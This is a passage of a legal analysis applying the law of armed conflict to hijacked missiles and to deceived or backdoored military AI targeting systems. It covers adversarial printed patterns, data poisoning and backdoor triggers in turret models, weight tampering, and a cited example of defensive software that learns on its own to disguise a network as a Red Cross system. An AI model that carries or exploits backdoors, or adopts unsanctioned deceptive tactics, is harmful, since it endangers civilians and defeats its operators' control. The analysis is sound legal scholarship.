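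Article 57 requires A to cancel an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military. But the law counts everything that is not a military objective as a civilian object, including an empty parking lot. On CCDCOE's reading, A therefore appears to break the ban on attacking civilian objects if it diverts the missile to an empty lot, even though most people would want it to do so. CCDCOE acknowledges this conflict and suggests two solutions, a legal defence for the attacker or a narrower definition of civilian objects, but develops neither.

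Haque's approach would give the operator a clearer instruction. Operators could lie about their motives, but this risk is limited because investigators can compare the place an operator chose with the alternatives. If the missile can destroy itself safely in the air or reach open sea, A can avoid the conflict.

### Sending a missile back

State A launches a missile at a military objective in State B. B expects the strike to kill and injure civilians, so it hacks the missile's network, gains control, and redirects the missile into a civilian neighbourhood in A.

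A's launch is an attack, and whether it is lawful depends mainly on the harm to civilians that A should have expected. B's redirection of the missile is a separate attack, because B knew, or could clearly foresee, that it would strike people under its adversary's control. This is true even if B acted in defence, since Article 49 covers violence "in offence or in defence".

B could reply that the law required it to act. Article 58(c) obliges a state to take necessary precautions to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations. Lawyers have traditionally read this as a duty to prepare, for example by building shelters. In *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021), van Benthem examines whether the duty continues once a missile is in the air. CCDCOE, drawing on that article, argues that the ordinary meaning of "precautions" does not rule out a continuing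 duty. If a state can turn an incoming missile away safely, it may therefore have a duty to do so.

This is a reasonable reading of the treaty, but states have not clearly accepted it. It would also apply well beyond hacking, since a duty to act against a missile in flight would seem to oblige a state with interceptors to use them where feasible to protect its civilians, not just its air bases.

The duty extends only to what is "feasible", which leaves room for military considerations. A state might argue that using a secret flaw against one missile would lead the enemy to fix the flaw, leaving a larger city exposed the following week. The state might also have only seconds to act and no way to test whether its commands will work.

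Van Benthem uses the word "feasible" to resolve the apparent conflict between protecting one's own civilians and sparing the enemy's. A step that breaks another legal rule is not feasible, so Article 58(c) cannot require it. B may have had a duty to turn the missile away, but that duty could not require sending it into a neighbourhood, and B violated the ban on attacking civilians by sending it there.

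This solution doesn't help A with the parking lot. Article 57 specifically requires an attacker to cancel or suspend the attack, while Article 58(c) lets the defender choose among lawful measures.

### Harm to a state's own people

The legal analysis changes if the missile comes down in territory that B controls. Suppose A launches another missile at a military objective in B, and B tries to take it over. A resists, and the missile crashes in a neighbourhood in B with no sign of a military objective. Investigators cannot establish who controlled it at the last moment when someone could have prevented the crash.

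A's launch is an attack even though the missile missed its target. CCDCOE concludes that B's hack is not an attack, because B did not direct violence against its adversary. IHL developed largely as limits on how enemies may treat each other, while domestic law and later human rights law governed how a state treats its own population.

The table applies this reasoning to other places where B might send the missile. The scenario itself covers only neighbourhoods in A and B.

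| Where B sends the missile | Is B's act an attack? | Main limits on B |
|---|---|---|
| A military base in A | Yes | Distinction, proportionality, feasible precautions |
| An empty field in A | Yes | Probably unlawful if the field counts as a civilian object |
| A town in B that A's forces occupy | Yes | The same rules as in A, because A controls the people there |
| A town that B controls | No | Constant care, Article 58, human rights law |
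| A town in a third state | Probably not, unless it starts a war with that state | The ban on the use of force, and sovereignty |

The gap is serious because if B diverts a missile from an army base into one of its own villages, neither the ban on attacking civilians nor the proportionality rule applies to that choice. The same problem could arise with the drones in Latvia, which is not a party to the war in Ukraine. If Russia deliberately steered them there, the first questions would be whether it used force against Latvia or violated its sovereignty.

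One way to narrow the gap is to treat the missile itself as the target. Shooting down an enemy missile is an act of violence against enemy property, and hacking it so that it crashes arguably is too. B would then be attacking a military object and would have to weigh the expected harm to civilians on the ground. This argument is strongest when B tries to destroy the missile and weaker when B only changes where it explodes.

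Even if B's hack is not an attack, it is a military operation, so B owes civilians constant care under Article 57(1). B may have breached that duty by starting something it could not control. It may also have breached Article 58(c) if it could predict that the struggle for control of the missile would put its own people at greater risk. A may also bear some responsibility if it failed to take feasible steps to secure the missile against hacking, though state practice does not yet clearly establish such a duty.

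### Who answers when both sides fight for control

The most direct rule on hijacked weapons is Rule 45 of the *Oslo Manual on Select Topics of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Dinstein and Dahl, 2020). Under it, a person who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its later use according to "the degree and the duration of the control exercised". If that person acts for a state, the state is also responsible. The manual is a restatement of the law by 15 experts, supported by the Norwegian defence ministry. It does not bind states, and its commentary represents only the views of a small drafting committee.

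The rule applies to remotely piloted aircraft, swarms, and highly automated or autonomous weapons. According to the commentary, a hacker with full control has the same duties under the law of war as the original operator, including distinction, proportionality and precautions. A hacker with less than full control is still responsible for the consequences if he or she knowingly picks the target. The commentary also covers a hacker who makes the enemy's own attacks indiscriminate, which is closer to interfering with a targeting model than to taking control of a missile.

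Counting how many seconds each side had control would be a poor way to apply the rule. Suppose B takes over A's missile a minute before impact and points it at a town. A regains control with 30 seconds left and needs only 10 to steer it into a lake, but does nothing. Both should answer for the deaths, because B aimed the missile at the town and A had full control and enough time to divert it.

The commentary also makes the more doubtful claim that if two adversaries compete for control of a weapon and it crashes and harms civilians, it may be "impossible to attribute" responsibility to either of them.

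This is plausible for a criminal trial, because a prosecutor would have to prove what a particular person did and intended, and might not be able to show whose command the missile followed. Rule 45 is mainly about individuals, so the comment may have been written with such cases in mind.

The claim is much less convincing for states. Investigators may not know who controlled the missile at the end, but they know that A launched it and that B hacked it. They can judge each decision by what the state knew at the time. CCDCOE takes a similar view and concludes that B bears at least some responsibility if it went ahead despite a predictable increase in danger to its own civilians.

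A court can hold a state responsible for harm without knowing who directly caused it, as the International Court of Justice did in the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The case differs from a missile hacked in flight because it did not involve two states struggling over one weapon.

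Whether B acted reasonably depends partly on its chance of success. Let $N$ be the number of civilians B expects the missile to kill if left alone, $F$ the number it expects to die if the hack fails, and $p$ the probability that the hack succeeds and nobody dies. Hacking lowers the expected number of deaths if

$$(1-p)F<N,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>1-\frac{N}{F}$$

If leaving the missile alone would kill 10 people, a failed hack would kill 30, and a successful hack would kill no one, hacking lowers the expected number of deaths only if its chance of success is better than two in three. The law sets no such formula, and B would have to estimate the death tolls and the chance of success very quickly. But a court could ask whether B had tested its method and whether it had any reason to think A would fight back.

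Sometimes neither state will have done anything wrong. A may have aimed a well-protected missile at a lawful target, and B may have had good reason to expect that its hack would save lives. The resulting deaths would be tragic but not unlawful, as can happen when a carefully maintained missile malfunctions.

### Two causes, one missile

In the last incident, A relies on flawed intelligence and aims a missile at a civilian neighbourhood in B, believing its target is a military objective. B also thinks the missile will hit the military objective, but hacks it and turns it slightly, sending it into the same neighbourhood. B's commander has told the hackers that this will let them accuse A of a war crime. Civilians die, and investigators cannot tell whether the hack made the harm greater or smaller.

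A's launch is again an attack. B deliberately sent the missile into a neighbourhood, but because B controlled that area, its act is again not an attack.

A also had a duty to do everything feasible to verify its target. An honest mistake does not necessarily breach that duty, but A had surveillance equipment that should have allowed it to identify the target precisely. Its checks therefore seem to have fallen short.

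Whether A is responsible for the deaths is harder to say. Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the harm would still have happened without a particular fact.

| Change to the facts | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A never launches the missile | The missile harms nobody |
| A aims at the right target | B still steers the missile into the neighbourhood |
| B leaves the missile alone | The missile still hits the neighbourhood |

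Under the test, the launch counts as a cause, but launching a missile at a military objective can be lawful. Neither of the wrongful acts, A's careless targeting and B's deliberate redirection, counts as a cause, because each would have led to a strike on the neighbourhood without the other.

Lawyers handle such cases by asking which chain of events actually led to the harm. If one person poisons a man and another shoots him dead before the poison works, the shooter killed him, even though he would have died anyway. CCDCOE similarly reasons that B's redirection replaced the path A had set, so B caused the deaths even though the missile would have hit civilians without B.

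According to the analysis, there are hints in the literature and in state practice that carelessness breaches the duty of precaution only if it has harmful consequences. If that is right, A's carelessness did not breach the duty, because B's hack caused the harm.

That would be a poor rule, because Article 57 sets out what people must do before and during an attack, and a commander can fail to check a target whether or not anyone later dies. The cause of particular deaths should count when deciding whether A must pay compensation for them, but that is a separate question. CCDCOE notes that the ban on attacking civilians does not require an attack to succeed, and it is hard to see why the duty to verify a target should differ.

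### What human rights law adds

Human rights law fills much of the gap that Article 49 leaves, because it protects people from their own government. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids a state to take life arbitrarily, even in war. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, says killing in line with IHL is generally not arbitrary. It also says the right to life covers threats a state could reasonably foresee, even if the state did not intend anyone to die.

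The law is easiest to apply when B steers the missile into a neighbourhood in order to blame A. CCDCOE finds a clear violation because B has deliberately exposed people under its own jurisdiction to lethal force for propaganda.

It also finds a violation in the struggle over the missile, because B hacked the missile without ensuring that B could control it afterwards. This standard seems too strict. No defender can guarantee success, and requiring certainty would forbid a hack with a 95% chance of saving a crowded hospital.

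The European Court of Human Rights has been more flexible about rescues. In 2002 Russian forces pumped gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and well over 100 hostages died. In *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011), which van Benthem cites, the court accepted the decision to use the gas but found that Russia had planned the rescue and medical care badly. A court applying that approach to B would look closely at how well B prepared, how likely it was to succeed and what help it gave afterwards.

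Turning a missile from a city towards a village is harder to justify, even if it saves many lives overall. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. It held that the state could not treat innocent passengers merely as a means of saving others. But that case was not about war, and the passengers were certain to die if the air force fired, whereas people in a village might reach shelter.

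Britain faced a similar choice in 1944, when its intelligence services used double agents to feed Germany false reports about where V-1 flying bombs were landing. They hoped the Germans would shorten their aim, so that more bombs would fall on the suburbs south of central London and fewer on the crowded centre. British officials knew the deception would put some people in greater danger to protect others, though they did not touch the bombs' controls.

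Human rights law is less certain to apply to A, because the people its missile hits live in another country. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia generally did not have jurisdiction over people caught in active fighting during its 2008 war with Georgia. In July 2025 the court took a broader view and held Russia responsible for attacks in eastern Ukraine, including the shooting down of the airliner MH17. B has human rights duties to people in its own towns whether or not the law applies abroad, so if it diverts a missile into one, its citizens may have a stronger human rights claim against B than against A.

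## When deceiving an enemy's AI counts as an attack

A hacker who takes over a missile chooses where it lands, but an adversary can also make a deployer's weapon fire at the wrong thing without touching its controls, by fooling its targeting model with a printed pattern. The most detailed legal analysis of such cases is *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) by Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague. Kwik asks when an adversary who deceives a machine takes on the legal duties of an attacker.

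Deceiving an enemy's AI usually does not count as an attack. Article 37(2) of AP I allows ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys and false information, as long as they break no other rule. An expert manual on air and missile warfare lists false optical and electronic signals among these ruses, and Kwik thinks that description fits adversarial inputs very well. If a bomb misses because of a decoy, the air force that dropped it is still the attacker. In the same way, a deployer whose model is tricked into classifying a bus as a launcher still has all of an attacker's duties, including taking precautions against tricks the deployer could foresee.

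The adversary has lighter duties in that case. It must take constant care to spare civilians, respect the basic rule of distinction, and take precautions for civilians under its control. It may not use a pattern that will obviously make a weapon go out of control in a crowded street. But the proportionality rule applies only to attacks, so the adversary does not have to weigh the civilian deaths it expects against its military gain. Even if the adversary breaks its duties, the deployer must still follow the rules on attacks.

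A cyber operation can be an attack because of its effects, even though computer code, like a sticker, is not violent in itself. The Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict for AI-Enabled Cyber Operations* quotes the Tallinn Manual's definition, under which a cyber operation is an attack if it is "reasonably expected" to injure or kill people or damage objects. Kwik applies the same idea to manipulated AI.

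### One turret, five aims

In this invented example, adapted from Kwik's, the deployer occupies a town and guards its base with an automatic gun turret that overlooks the road to the market. The turret fires at anyone its model labels as an armed enemy fighter. The adversary can print a pattern that causes the model to mislabel people.

Kwik describes a similar hypothetical scenario in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). A market vendor hands out toy turtles that sentry guns misclassify as rifles, and dozens of villagers die. Kwik wrote that this could happen with the technology available at the time. That may be too confident, because the researchers who made the real turtle had full access to the classifier they fooled. But a fixed turret is probably easier to fool than a drone, because it views people at close range and the adversary can watch it for weeks.

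Kwik sorts manipulations by what the adversary wants and knows, using three states of mind from criminal law. A person acts purposely if they want the harm, knowingly if they are virtually certain of it, and recklessly if they think it very likely and go ahead anyway.

| Kwik's strategy | What the adversary does | State of mind about harm | Is it an attack? | Duties the adversary takes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
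| Military false positive | Sells printed bags to the deployer's soldiers so that the turret shoots them | Purposeful towards soldiers; may be knowing or reckless towards civilians | Yes | Verifying targets, proportionality, feasible precautions |
| Civilian false positive | Gives the bags to shoppers so that the turret shoots them | Purposeful towards civilians | Yes | The same, but the act is unlawful whatever precautions it takes |
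| Agnostic false positive | Spreads the bags around so that the turret wastes its fire on anything | At most knowing | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable | The same as for a military false positive, if it is an attack |
| False negative | Gives its own soldiers printed uniforms that hide them | Expects no harm from the pattern | Usually not | Only the general duties, such as constant care |
| Random loss of accuracy | Hands out bags that cause errors of any kind | At most reckless | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable | The same as for a military false positive, if it is an attack |

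The military false positive can be lawful, since a soldier carrying a shopping bag is still a combatant, but the bag may later be carried by a civilian. Kwik suggests that an adversary could trigger a manipulation only when few civilians are nearby, but a pattern printed on a bag cannot be switched off. A careful adversary would have to put the pattern on something only soldiers wear. An adversary that goes ahead expecting excessive harm to civilians carries out an indiscriminate attack, and those responsible may be guilty of a war crime.

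An adversary might aim the turret at civilians to discredit the deployer. Kwik points out that public outrage could force the deployer to withdraw an otherwise effective fleet of turrets, and could turn the town against the occupiers. The method is plainly illegal, but it would suit a poor insurgent group because it requires only a printer and some skilled engineers.

In the agnostic version, the adversary wants to keep the turret busy while it moves a column of soldiers, and does not care whether the turret shoots a person, a barrel or a tree. Kwik thinks this indifference is legally irrelevant. If the adversary can foresee that some shots will hit people, it is attacking, even if it does not know who they will be. Such hits are foreseeable near a busy market. If the adversary tied the same bags to fence posts in an empty field, there would be little foreseeable harm to people.

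A uniform that hides soldiers from the turret makes the turret less violent, so by default Kwik does not count using one as an attack. He notes a broader view, based on work by the lawyer Nils Melzer, that seriously weakening an enemy's military capacity could also count. The choice between these views matters little here, because hiding soldiers from a gun adds hardly any risk to civilians. If the hidden soldiers then open fire, their shooting is itself an attack.

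Random loss of accuracy is the easiest effect to achieve, and an adversary may want it only to make the deployer distrust the turret and switch it off. The errors could stop the turret from firing or make it shoot at the sky. Kwik gives the example of an automatic weapon that protects convoys from ambush. An adversary who makes it unreliable in towns cannot know that it will shoot civilians, but should expect it to. An adversary who makes a turret beside a market unreliable is in much the same position.

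Kwik's table leaves out who controls the place where the harm happens. The shoppers in this example live under the deployer's occupation. If the adversary handed out the bags in one of its own towns, CCDCOE's reasoning on redirected missiles suggests that this would not be an attack, because the violence would not be against the adversary's enemy. Kwik's example of Britain's false reports to Germany in the Second World War has the same problem, because he classes it as an agnostic false positive although the people in danger were British.

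### Three tests of responsibility

Under the commentary to Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a hacker who only partly controls a weapon is responsible for the consequences if they knowingly choose the target or type of target, or intend the weapon to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately. According to the commentary, if the interference has the foreseeable but unintended effect of making the enemy's attacks indiscriminate, it will probably conflict with the duty of constant care and the duty to protect one's own civilians.

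Kwik concludes that in this last case the deployer remains the attacker, because the commentary would otherwise have cited the rules on indiscriminate attacks. The commentary's wording supports him, since it describes the attacks as those of the "adverse party". But the passage is poorly drafted, because it refers back to a hacker who intends to harm civilians and so, read literally, does not cover one who merely foresees the harm.

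In work that Kwik quotes, Bill Boothby, a retired British air commodore and military lawyer, describes a parry as turning violence away from its intended object. A person who parries does not become the attacker, because he is not taking control of the weapon "with a view to using it as his weapon". He would be the attacker if he could effectively decide what kind of thing the weapon will hit.

Kwik's test is whether the adversary could reasonably foresee the harm. It differs from the other two when the adversary knows that the turret will fire into the crowd but does not want it to. Suppose six of the adversary's soldiers have to cross the road, and the turret can fire at only one target at a time. The adversary hands out the bags to draw the turret's fire and expects about two shoppers to die.

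Under the Oslo Manual, as Kwik reads it, the deployer is the attacker and the adversary has at most breached its general duties. Boothby's test gives a similar answer, because the adversary is defending itself and does not want to use the turret against anyone. Under Kwik's test, the adversary is attacking the market, so it must weigh two deaths against the value of getting six soldiers across and look for a less risky way to do so.

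If the adversary expected dozens of deaths, the deception would probably be unlawful under all three tests, because the duty of constant care already rules out an obvious massacre. The choice of test matters more when the expected harm is smaller, since only the proportionality rule requires the adversary to weigh that harm against the military gain. The choice also affects prosecution, because launching an indiscriminate attack can be a war crime under Article 85 of AP I, but that article does not cover a mere breach of constant care.

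Kwik defends his test by pointing to a gap in protection that arises when the deployer alone has an attacker's duties. Even a careful deployer may be unable to notice the pattern before the turret fires, and so unable to carry out those duties, whereas the adversary knows about the pattern and can decide not to use it. This is a good argument, and it makes Kwik's test the best of the three for civilians.

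The test also covers some very old tactics, such as using smoke to blind a guided bomb. Kwik classes this as causing a random loss of accuracy, because the bomb may still hit its target, or it may land in a field or among houses. A force that makes smoke to protect its own headquarters in an occupied city could therefore count as the attacker. It could still defend itself, but it would have to judge within seconds whether the likely harm to civilians was excessive.

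Kwik describes responsibility as transferring from one side to the other, although he says the deployer must still monitor its systems and step in when they go wrong. But responsibility may not need to transfer. CCDCOE treats launching a missile and redirecting it as separate attacks, and a shot from a deceived turret could likewise count as an attack by both sides. This would still be fair to a careful deployer, because the law requires only feasible precautions.

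### Backdoors and ordinary poisoning

To consider how certain harm must be before it counts as foreseeable, Kwik imagines an adversary who poisons a weapon's training data so that the weapon fires too readily. The deployer will not use the weapon until next month, and then only if and where it chooses. He thinks this harm is too abstract to make the poisoning an attack, though it may breach the duty of constant care. The delay also gives the deployer time to test the weapon and find the fault.

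A backdoor gives the adversary much more control over when and where the turret fires, and at whom. Suppose the turret's model learned in training to fire at anyone near a certain printed symbol. The adversary can carry the symbol to the gate when only soldiers are there, or to the market at its busiest hour. If every turret runs the same model, the symbol works on all of them. Kwik therefore considers backdoors the manipulations most likely to be attacks. The attack would normally occur when somebody shows the turret the symbol, not when the adversary plants the backdoor.

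Kwik's treatment of ordinary poisoning may be too generous when the deployer buys many copies of a weapon. Suppose the poisoned data gives each turret a 2% chance of wrongly shooting a civilian in its first month, and the deployer installs 200 turrets in different towns. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one turret shoots a civilian is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{200}\approx 98\%$$

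The adversary could be almost sure that this would happen somewhere, even if it could not predict where. That seems to meet the Tallinn Manual's standard of reasonable expectation. Kwik objects that nobody can calculate proportionality for hypothetical future uses of a weapon. He is right, but an adversary that expects harm it cannot limit has a reason not to tamper with the data.

### Uniforms that make a turret see a civilian or a medic

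Uniforms that hide soldiers from an AI-controlled turret are camouflage, which is lawful. The law is less settled if the uniforms work by making the turret label the soldiers as people it must not shoot.

Article 37(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to trust in a legal protection in order to betray that trust. Standard examples are pretending to surrender and pretending to be a civilian. Suppose soldiers approach an AI-controlled turret in uniforms printed with a pattern that makes it label them as Red Cross staff. The turret holds its fire, and the soldiers shoot the guards behind it.

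Kwik (2024) preferred the view that this is not perfidy, arguing that the article is about deceiving a human being and that a machine only carries out its program. Price (2020) had reached a similar conclusion about an operation that kills enemy officials through security flaws in their pacemakers. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that case was perfidy, but Price sided with those who replied that "confidence presupposes human involvement". Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, also concluded that AI lacks the mental state the article requires, so perfidy against an autonomous system may be impossible under current law.

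The answer is easier if the turret has an operator, because the pattern can then mislead a person, such as a guard who sees "Red Cross" on the screen and cancels the shot.

Two of these writers have since taken the opposite view. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by Samuel White, Kwik and Velenczei, describes a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that broadcasts humanitarian codes. The defenders' surveillance software classifies the convoy as medical, and a second system holds back its weapons. The convoy then launches drones that kill the defenders. White, Kwik and Velenczei call this perfidy even though no person misread a signal. Their proposed test is whether a false claim to protection made the system hold its fire, not whether the system believed anything.

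White and his colleagues' best argument is about incentives. The more reliably a force programs its weapons to spare medics, the easier those weapons are for an enemy to exploit. If exploiting them were lawful, forces would have a reason to build weapons that ignore the red cross, and real medics would die. They add that software can repeat a successful trick across a whole fleet, whereas human perfidy needs people willing to carry it out.

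This fits the purpose of the rule better than its wording, since Article 37 refers to leading an enemy "to believe" something. Kwik mentioned in 2024 that the machine could be treated as an extension of the deployer's will, which would get around this problem. On that view, the people who set the turret to spare medics were trusting that enemies would not pose as medics. A criminal court might still hesitate, because the statute of the International Criminal Court requires judges to interpret crimes strictly. It may therefore be easier to show that a state broke the rule than to convict a soldier for it.

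The adversary's engineers may also not know which label their pattern produces. They can see that the turret does not fire at the uniforms, but the label appears on the deployer's screen. Kwik thinks intent to abuse legal protection is harder to establish in such a case. White and his colleagues likewise treat intent and knowledge as decisive. One unwelcome result is that engineers who test the pattern on a substitute model and see the label "medic" face more legal risk than engineers who avoid looking.

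### Emblems

The rule in Article 38 against misusing the red cross and similar emblems does not depend on deceiving anyone. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), by Kwik and the technologist Adriaan Wiese, calls the prohibition absolute, so it probably makes no difference whether a person or a machine sees the false emblem. The misuse does not have to be intentional either. Their example is software that defends a military network, learns that hackers tend to leave the Red Cross alone, and disguises the network as a Red Cross system without being instructed to.

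A printed uniform is a harder case because the rule protects a sign, and the pattern may look nothing like a red cross to a person. Kwik and Wiese describe a similar dispute about computer networks, where lawyers disagree on whether an internet address or a domain name can count as an emblem. On a narrow reading, a pattern that only a machine recognizes as a red cross is not an emblem, so any ban would have to come from the perfidy rule.

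The table applies these rules to four labels the turret might give the soldiers.

| The turret's label | The soldiers only slip past | The soldiers use the opening to kill the guards |
|---|---|---|
| No person | Lawful ruse | Lawful ruse followed by an ordinary attack |
| Civilian | Probably lawful, much like camouflage | Perfidy, if deceiving a machine is enough |
| Red Cross staff | Unlawful if the pattern counts as an emblem | Also perfidy, if deceiving a machine is enough |
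| The deployer's own soldier | Disputed | Unlawful if the pattern counts as an enemy uniform or sign |

The second column covers what some lawyers call simple perfidy, where soldiers abuse a legal protection without killing, injuring or capturing anyone. In a 2024 article, Kwik calls this undesirable because it weakens trust in the law. Kwik and Wiese still think posing as a civilian is generally permissible for purely defensive purposes. Lawyers disagree about posing as the enemy's own side. Some read the ban as covering only attacks, while others extend it to any use that protects or helps a military operation.

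The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing a digital emblem that computers can authenticate with a certificate. Kwik and Wiese think defensive software would be extremely unlikely to forge it, and imitating it with a printed pattern should be just as hard. But the turret could not safely treat everyone without the certificate as unprotected, because medics are protected whether or not they display an emblem.

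### Invented civilians

Some targeting software may hold fire when it detects too many civilians around a target. An adversary could put printed panels on the roof above its ammunition store so that the software detects thirty people there. AP I forbids human shielding, which means using protected people to deter an attack. It is unclear whether this prohibition applies when the people do not exist.

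Kwik's first instinct is that the ban does not cover this trick, because the ban is meant to keep civilians out of danger and the trick endangers nobody. He compares it to a rumour that families are living next to an arms depot, which a careless enemy believes without checking. He accepts that lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

The trick could be called shielding because the adversary gets the same benefit by exploiting the enemy's respect for the same rule. It may also endanger real people later, since a deployer who discovers that half of the crowds on its screens are fake may start to discount all of them. That danger is serious, but a printed panel is not a person, so Kwik's first instinct fits the text better. If the adversary uses the pause to kill the deployer's soldiers, perfidy may be the better charge, because Article 37 covers false beliefs about a duty to give protection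 as well as a right to receive it.

### Proving intent

Kwik's categories depend on what the adversary wanted and knew, which investigators cannot observe. Boothby concedes that the intent behind such fine distinctions is "likely to be difficult to establish". The evidence may be secret, and the adversary can remove a panel or collect the bags before anyone examines them.

Kwik replies that criminal courts regularly infer a state of mind from the evidence, and that the technical details of a manipulation are good evidence. An adversary that used a backdoor had so much control over the result that it almost certainly wanted that result. He therefore urges deployers to keep proper records and examine their systems after every incident, since often only they can work out what happened. He adds that the framework is mainly for commanders acting in good faith who want to know their duties before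 they use a pattern.

The inference works less well for printed bags. An adversary could use the same bag to get shoppers killed or only to distract the turret, so examining it will not reveal the motive. A commercial design might also confuse the turret by accident. Investigators could check for that by testing random patterns in the same colours, as the Fraunhofer researchers did with camouflage. The deployer would also hold most of the evidence, and it has an interest in blaming the adversary for its own turret's mistakes.

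But Kwik's test requires less proof of motive than the other two. To prove an attack, investigators need only show that the adversary could foresee the harm, and handing out the bags at a crowded market would be strong evidence that it could. Its motive would still affect which rule it broke. Under Boothby's test or the Oslo Manual, an adversary could escape an attacker's duties by insisting that it never wanted the turret to hit anyone in particular.

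In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, published by the Lieber Institute in August 2026, Boothby still finds it difficult to call a mere deflection an attack, but he sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of a weapon and uses it to cause harm. He considers the many cases in between unsettled and his own thoughts preliminary, and he hopes that a new research project by Kwik on defences against military AI will bring some clarity.

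The foreseeability test is also hard to apply to some of those cases. In his October 2024 article, Kwik considers an adversary who slips a false drone into a swarm whose drones coordinate with one another. Neither side may be able to predict what the swarm will do next, so it is unclear who should bear the main responsibility for the harm. If a manipulated model advises a commander, the adversary would have to foresee that the commander would accept the bad advice. Boothby describes a case in which one side's AI selects the target and the other side's automatic defences interfere, sending the weapon into civilians. He asks whether international criminal law can sensibly apply when machines made both choices.

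## Who is responsible when a compromised system kills civilians

Manipulating a military AI system can make the adversary an attacker, but it does not release the deployer, whose own forces fired the weapon, from responsibility. The extent of that responsibility depends largely on what the deployer knew and did beforehand.

In this invented case, eight buses and two aid trucks leave a besieged town that the adversary holds. The evacuation is improvised, so nobody has told the deployer about it. A drone films the convoy from high up, and the deployer's targeting system labels the buses as rocket launchers. An analyst checks the video and sees ten large vehicles, their shapes obscured by tarpaulins and luggage. No protected site is nearby. A commander approves the strike, and 31 people die, including four aid workers from a neutral country. Investigators later find that someone had tampered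 with the system. Both warring states are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (AP I).

| Version | How the tampering happened | What the deployer knew |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable backdoor | The adversary poisoned a public dataset years earlier, and the colours of the tarpaulins trigger the false label. | Nothing. It tested the system thoroughly, and no available method would have found the backdoor. |
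| Unrepaired flaw | The adversary used a flaw in an update server to replace the model's weights. | Its security team had reported the flaw six weeks earlier. A repair was ready, but the unit kept postponing it. |
| Concealed breach | The adversary broke into the supplier's computers and altered the model before delivery. | Nothing. The supplier discovered the break-in and kept quiet to protect its contract. |
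| Private hackers | A group that supports the adversary changed the weights through a flaw nobody had known about. | Nothing. Its defences were good, and the group's ties to the adversary state are unclear. |

### Duties before the strike

Article 36 of AP I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that software like the targeting system can count as a means or method of warfare, though the deployer might say that it needs no review because it fires nothing. Her reading makes sense because a state that reviewed the missile but not the software choosing its targets would leave out the part more likely to go wrong.

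The treaty sets no minimum reliability for a weapon to pass review. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in its commentary that reviewers should consider a weapon's normal use and need not foresee every possible misuse, because troops can use almost any lawful weapon unlawfully. Enemy interference is a normal condition of war, like bad weather, so reviewers should test for it even if a deployer tries to classify it as misuse.

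Article 57 requires feasible precautions, including verifying the target, for each strike. Article 58, which protects civilians under a party's control, binds the adversary in the convoy case because the adversary holds the town. It would bind the deployer if the same system watched roads behind the deployer's lines. CCDCOE suggests that precautions under Article 58 can include separating military from civilian networks and setting up ways to detect weaknesses in them.

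Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions imposes a broader duty on states to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them. It binds every state, including those outside AP I, such as the United States, and applies in peacetime, when much of the work on a targeting model is done. Boutin interprets it as a duty to design AI that can comply with the law and to abandon any system that cannot. States must also test what they buy and question their suppliers, since "wilful blindness is not an excuse".

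### Is there a duty to keep intruders out?

None of these provisions mentions hacking. CCDCOE argues that feasible precautions under Article 57 should include protecting a missile's control system against intrusion, as far as realistically possible. It concedes that no state practice or legal statement by states explicitly supports this, and claims only that the text and purpose of the rules do not exclude the duty.

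Article 57 is an awkward basis for a duty to secure weapons against hacking. Its main obligations fall on people who "plan or decide upon an attack", and an engineer who set up a server three years earlier did neither. Armed forces secure their weapons, but because they have military reasons for this, the practice does not show that they accept a legal duty. A strict duty would also let an adversary hack a weapon and then blame the deployer for its poor security.

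The argument is stronger if it starts from the duty to verify targets. A commander who uses software to check a target treats its output as evidence. If the commander knows that the enemy can alter that evidence, the check is worth little, and the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target requires another check. This reasoning covers known or strongly suspected weaknesses, but it doesn't create a general standard of cybersecurity for weapons. Such a standard would have to rest on the vaguer duty to ensure respect for international humanitarian law.

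In the version with the unrepaired flaw, suppose the repair meant switching the system off for 12 hours. A commander facing an enemy offensive might have good reason to wait a few days, but 12 hours is only about 1.2% of six weeks. While it waited, the unit could have limited the system to areas without civilians or confirmed its targets with a source unaffected by the flaw. A deployer that did none of this would find it very hard to show that it had taken all feasible precautions.

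### When an update needs a new review

The ICRC advises states to repeat a legal review when a modification alters a weapon's function. That test does not suit AI very well, because retraining can leave a model's function unchanged while changing which vehicles it mislabels as launchers. Suppose an update raises accuracy on 10,000 test scenes from 97% to 98% but also raises the number of buses labelled as launchers from 10 to 20. A reviewer who looks only at overall accuracy would approve it. A better check is to run both versions on the same scenes and examine every object whose label changed from civilian to military.

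A more useful test is whether the earlier evidence still holds for the system in use. The table applies that test to some common changes, which the treaty does not discuss.

| Change | Is a new legal review needed? |
|---|---|
| A repair to the login software | No, if a comparison shows that the model's outputs are the same |
| Retraining on new images | Yes, at least of errors that could harm civilians |
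| Compressing the model for a drone's onboard computer | Yes, because the compressed model may behave differently |
| Letting the system fire without human approval | Yes, a full review |
| Discovery of a flaw in an unchanged system | Yes, if the original approval assumed that the flaw did not exist |

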